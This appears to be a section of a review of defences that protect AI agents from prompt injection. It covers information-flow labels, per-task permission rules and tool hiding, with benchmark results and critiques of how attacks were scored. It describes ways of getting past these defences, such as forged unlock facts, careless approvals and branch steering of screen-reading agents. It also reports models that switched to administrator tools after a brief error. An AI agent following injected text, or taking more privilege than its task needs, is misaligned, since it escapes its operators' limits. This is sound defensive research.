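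The summary may still contain an attacker's false claims. PFI alerts the user whenever labelled data is about to enter an action that the untrusted agent could not perform itself, and it treats the final answer as such an action. The alert includes the data, its source and its destination. If a task requires the trusted agent to follow a document, such as an installation guide, PFI shows the agent the text only if the user approves.

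Kim and colleagues tested PFI with four models on a modified version of the AgentDojo benchmark and on file-handling tasks from AgentBench. They measured the share of tasks that an agent completed without any attack succeeding. Across the models, this share rose from 27.84% for an ordinary agent to 55.67% for PFI on AgentDojo, and from 2.63% to 67.79% on AgentBench. No attack succeeded against PFI on either benchmark.

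PFI also completed fewer legitimate tasks. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the ordinary agent completed 81.44% of tasks if attacks are ignored, and PFI completed 61.86%. Kim and colleagues analysed 108 tasks that only the ordinary agent had completed, and attributed 76% of PFI's failures to the trusted agent misusing labels or asking the untrusted agent poor questions. PFI took 63% longer on AgentDojo and cost 88% more to run.

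PFI's score of zero successful attacks depends partly on a scoring rule. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful if PFI alerted the user, because the user might then refuse the request. PFI raised an average of 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task. An agent that raised an alert for every tool call also scored zero, with 4.11 alerts per task. PFI thus achieved the same score with 64% fewer alerts, but the test did not measure whether real users would refuse the right requests.

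CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also uses two separate models, but the trusted one writes the whole plan before the system reads any untrusted data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the system, an interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. The second model extracts values from untrusted text and cannot give instructions to the planner. The interpreter stores each value with tags and, before every tool call, checks the tags against policies written as short Python functions.

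For the office worker, the plan would be to read the morning's messages, summarise them and send the summary to the manager. As with other fixed plans, the hidden instructions could distort the summary but not add a second message. The tags deal with a weakness in the dual LLM pattern, because a policy can use them to block any message that would send private data to an address from an untrusted source.

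According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences: removing unneeded tools, marking untrusted text, and placing reminders of the user's request around that text. The paper describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest. It also extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, where hostile text stored in a database can pass from one agent to another.

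### Labels for who wrote data and who may read it

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. If an agent combines a document that A, B and C may read with one that B, C and D may read, only B and C may read the result. If either document is untrusted, the result is also untrusted.

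FIDES checks these labels before a tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if the model's context contained no untrusted text when it selected the action. Another allows a message only if every recipient has permission to read everything in it. The policies can also treat parts of a call differently. For example, the office agent could send an untrusted summary as long as the decision to send it and the manager's address came from trusted sources.

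Like PFI, FIDES can hide untrusted text from the planner and have a second model process it. It hides only data whose labels would restrict the planner's later actions, so trusted fields stay visible to the planner. When the planner needs information from a hidden email, FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no, as in the map-reduce pattern. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it.

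The FIDES tests used AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a single attack template known to work well against that model. Injections succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with the checks on. Hiding text from the planner was therefore not enough on its own, because the planner could choose to reveal the text and then act on it.

The table gives the share of legitimate tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

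| AgentDojo environment | Unprotected agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than a basic agent with the same policy checks. But it completed only 50% of tasks on average, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. A company that already uses an unprotected agent would notice that drop more than the 8-point gain.

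Part of this loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with hidden variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are old, and current ones may well lose fewer tasks. But FIDES blocked other tasks by design. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, which a policy against acting on untrusted text must block. Even with a better model, those tasks would stay blocked unless somebody declared the file trustworthy.

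The formal guarantee is called explicit secrecy, and it means that the agent's steps never copy a secret to a place the attacker can see. Let g be the effect on stored data of a sequence of steps the agent might carry out. Let d₁ and d₂ be any two versions of the data that differ only in their secrets, so that they look the same to the attacker. The sequence satisfies explicit secrecy if g(d₁) and g(d₂) also look the same to the attacker.

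The guarantee does not stop an attacker from inferring secrets from the agent's actions. If an agent books a public meeting room only when a confidential email mentions a takeover, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the email. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because preventing such inferences would mean banning almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret. The guarantee also does not cover clues from timing and network traffic. It assumes that the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and it is only useful if the labels are correct.

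### Rules about which calls an agent may make

Ji and colleagues' SEAgent monitors an agent's actions without changing the agent's design. Someone first labels every agent, tool and reference database with fixed security attributes. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between these components, including across several turns of conversation. Policies then determine whether to allow a path, block it or ask the user. A policy could block any path from a tool that reads guests' messages to one that unlocks the front door.

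Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAgent in their tests, which used InjecAgent and AgentDojo and covered indirect injection, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and confused deputies. They also report that SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent and rarely blocked a legitimate action. However, they measured this on two different benchmarks, API-Bank and one from AWS, so the results do not show that the same policies stop every attack and allow nearly every task in the same setting.

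Fixed labels work well for dangers that depend on the kind of tool. They help less when the right and wrong actions use the same tool, as when the office agent could write to either the manager or a stranger. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets rules for each task that cover the arguments of a call as well as the tool's name.

Before any email enters its context, a language model reads the worker's request and the list of tools, then writes rules for what the agent may do. The rules might allow the agent to read the morning's messages, look up the manager's address and send a message. Ordinary software blocks any call that no rule allows. The language model can propose changes to the rules as the agent learns more. After the agent finds the manager's address, for example, the model can propose allowing messages only to that address.

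An attacker might get the language model to propose a harmful rule, so Progent checks each change with a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) the set under the proposed one, Progent applies the change automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval, so the set of allowed calls never grows without it. This does not guarantee that the first policy was correct or that the approver judges changes well.

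On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of test cases without Progent and in 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. To simulate a careless user, the researchers had the software automatically approve every expansion of the agent's permissions. The formal guarantee therefore contributed little to these results, which mainly measure how well the language model wrote rules. The results are encouraging for ordinary use, where people may well approve everything.

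Without later changes, the initial policy reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the rate was 0%, and only 6% of changes were expansions. The remaining failures on ASB mostly involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think a person would also have trouble telling them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Rules they wrote by hand with this knowledge stopped those attacks too.

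*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and because hostile text in a tool's result could cause an update that relaxes those policies. The solver helps prevent this only if somebody refuses the harmful expansion. It can compare two policies but can't determine what the worker wanted, so the guarantees still depend on the policies being correct and complete.

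MiniScope chooses among the permissions, called scopes, that online services such as Google's already let users grant to applications. One scope might allow an application to read a calendar, and some scopes include others. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope orders scopes by which ones include others, then uses an optimisation program to choose the remaining option with the lowest penalty.

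Checking whether one permission includes another often does not settle which is least. Suppose a task could be done with permission either to read every file or to edit one folder. Neither permission includes the other, so which is "least" depends on whether the operator worries more about leaks or unwanted changes. MiniScope chooses between such permissions with a cost model, so whoever sets the costs in effect decides which kind of harm matters more. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether the best answer is unique.

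*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several popular frameworks for building agents and found that they typically control which tools an agent has but do not authorise each call by default. Such control is too coarse for the office worker's agent, which needs the sending tool. Shi and colleagues found the same weakness in a defence that removes unneeded tools at the start of a task. It let more attacks through than Progent and caused more tasks to fail, because it could only allow or block each tool entirely.

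### Models that choose more power than they need

Instead of enforcing least privilege, operators could rely on the model to choose the narrowest suitable tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this when nobody is attacking them. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offered three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones. Two language models and human reviewers checked that any one of the six could complete the task. The low-privilege tools returned a temporary error the first time the agent used them, while the high-privilege tools worked immediately.

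In one scenario, a user asks an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent tries an ordinary enrolment tool and receives a message that the service is briefly unavailable and that it should try again. It then uses an administrator's tool that overrides the enrolment rules, although it has not tried two other ordinary tools.

Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made unnecessary use more likely even in the better models. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

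These rates probably overstate how often models turn to high-privilege tools in ordinary work, because in the tests every low-privilege tool failed at first and no high-privilege tool ever did. But real services do fail, and a model that responds by using an administrator's tool is dangerous even without an attacker.

General safety training did not stop agents from using high-privilege tools unnecessarily. Yang and colleagues applied an existing method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, a score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but unnecessary use of high-privilege tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For Ministral-8B, such use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Learning to refuse harmful requests evidently does not teach an agent to choose narrow tools for harmless ones.

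Telling models in the system prompt to prefer tools with few privileges and to retry before escalating helped, but less once the ordinary tools began to fail. Training models to do this worked better. Yang and colleagues first gave models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised early escalation. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a smaller reasoning model reached 18.9%. The trained models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use. The training scenarios were new but followed the same design as the test, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools.

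Even after this training, the best model took more power than it needed in nearly a fifth of scenarios. If an agent should never use an administrator's tool for enrolments, the operator has to withhold that tool. Training is still useful alongside such limits. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that permissions usually take effect only when an agent tries to act, not while it plans. An agent may therefore plan to use a broad tool, be refused, and fail at a task that a narrower tool could have completed. A model trained to prefer narrow tools should fail this way less often.

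Progent suggests that it is sensible to let the model propose permissions and give them up as it works, but not expand them by itself.

### Hiding risky tools until the agent needs them

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose removing dangerous tools from the agent's menu until they are both necessary and authorised. Each tool comes with a description of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. A risky tool also has a set α of facts that must be established before the agent may use it. If s is the set of facts established so far, the system offers a risky tool only if it belongs to the chosen route to the goal and

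α ⊆ s.

In an email task, the sending tool would stay hidden until a trusted step had confirmed the recipient. An agent that only had to summarise the message would never receive the sending tool. The software must also reject calls to hidden tools, because a model could otherwise call them by name.

Iyer and Babu built their own benchmark with 100 tools. When all the tools were available, a simulated agent that obeyed every injected instruction called the dangerous tool 100% of the time. A filter that offered only the tools needed for the next step, without considering risk, reduced this to 25%. Their system reduced it to 0% while still completing every task. Seven commercially hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro, had the same rates of 25% with the filter and 0% with Iyer and Babu's system.

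The agreement among the seven models is weaker evidence than it looks. Iyer and Babu designed exactly 25% of the attack tasks (20 of 80) so that the simpler filter would offer a dangerous tool too early. Where the hosting service allowed it, they also forced the model to choose one of the tools offered, so a model offered only a dangerous tool could hardly refuse. The experiment confirms that models can't call a tool the software withholds, but it is little guide to how often an attack would succeed in an ordinary office.

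A more informative test allowed injected text to forge the facts that unlock a tool. The attack success rate went back up to 25%, so the protection works only if those facts come from the user or a verified system record, not from the text of an email. The system also does not check a tool's arguments once the tool is unlocked, so an attacker might still influence what the agent does with it.

The system's penalty for risky routes also needed tuning. When Iyer and Babu set it too low, the system chose a short route through a dangerous tool but then did not unlock the tool. The agent failed 11% of all tasks, including half of those that needed an authorised risky action. A higher penalty avoided these failures but used about 17% more tokens than the simpler filter.

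### Who set the limits, and what counted as harm

Most of these zeros came from tests in which the researchers had set the limits themselves. Kim and colleagues wrote PFI's policies by hand. Costa and colleagues wrote the policies for FIDES and marked as untrusted every data field that at least one AgentDojo attack used. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, the risk ratings and the attacks. This is a fair way to test whether a mechanism works when configured correctly, but it leaves out the hardest part of using one, which is that a company has to label its own data without knowing where an attacker will write. Progent tested that part more directly by having a model write the rules, and its results with those rules were low but not zero.

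A count of zero successful attacks also depends on what the scorers counted as an attack. AgentDojo's own checker recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its policies on, but Costa and colleagues discounted all three after inspecting them. They give three reasons for such corrections. In some cases, the checker had wrongly counted an action that the policy blocked. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message that contained no link and revealed nothing confidential. In the rest, the attack changed only the text that the agent produced.

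The last two kinds can still harm someone. An injected instruction could make the summary leave out an urgent message, and the agent would then send the manager an incomplete report through a permitted call to the right address. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could cause an empty summary, and suggest a stricter policy that also requires the contents of the outgoing message to be trusted. But that policy would stop the agent from sending any summary of strangers' email.

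Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as one that leads a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product over other valid choices. They also exclude attacks that change only the agent's text. PFI covers more of this harm, because Kim and colleagues count false data in a message or answer as a successful attack. However, PFI relies on asking the user, who may not know the data is false.

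Surapani and colleagues write that there are no agreed criteria for judging systems that enforce least privilege. They recommend measuring wrongly refused actions, the burden on users and delay, as well as the attacks prevented. These measures would make the systems' drawbacks easier to compare. For example, PFI asked for the user's attention more than once per task, whereas FIDES refused actions outright and completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. A bank might reasonably prefer refusals for payments, while someone organising a holiday might accept interruptions to get more done.

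### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Rewording an attack does not get it past a fixed rule, so an attacker who understands the defence would look for a wrong label, a careless approval or a harmful action that the rules permit. Tests with stock attacks seldom cover these weaknesses. The tests of FIDES used one attack template, and AgentDojo and InjecAgent predate all of these systems.

Shi and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that exploited users' mistakes, and report that Progent still substantially reduced the attack's success. They list mistaken approvals and ambiguous requests among Progent's limitations, since either can give an agent more permissions than its task needs.

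Outside tests of an earlier system, IsolateGPT, show the risk of relying on a developer's own results. IsolateGPT gives each application its own agent and asks the user about unplanned calls between applications. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison, attacks succeeded in 72.16% of AgentDojo tasks, partly because it did not stop injections that stayed within one application. Ji and colleagues also bypassed it with a poisoned reference database. Both teams were promoting a replacement, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses. The results for PFI, SEAgent, FIDES and Progent come from the teams that built them, and rivals might find weaknesses in those systems too.

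Agents that operate a screen are especially hard to protect. Progent cannot yet handle graphical interfaces. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with clear meanings, which a mouse click lacks. A screen-operating agent also normally looks at the screen before each action, so a planner isolated from untrusted content would have to plan without seeing the screen.

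In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have a trusted model write a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each expected situation. A second model looks at the screen and identifies which situation applies. This guarantees that injected instructions cannot add a step to the plan, even when the agent has to read hostile web pages.

But an attacker who controls part of the screen may mislead the second model about what is there, and so influence which branch the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and show that it could take an agent to a malicious website even though every step the agent took was in the original plan. They conclude that such agents need further defences.
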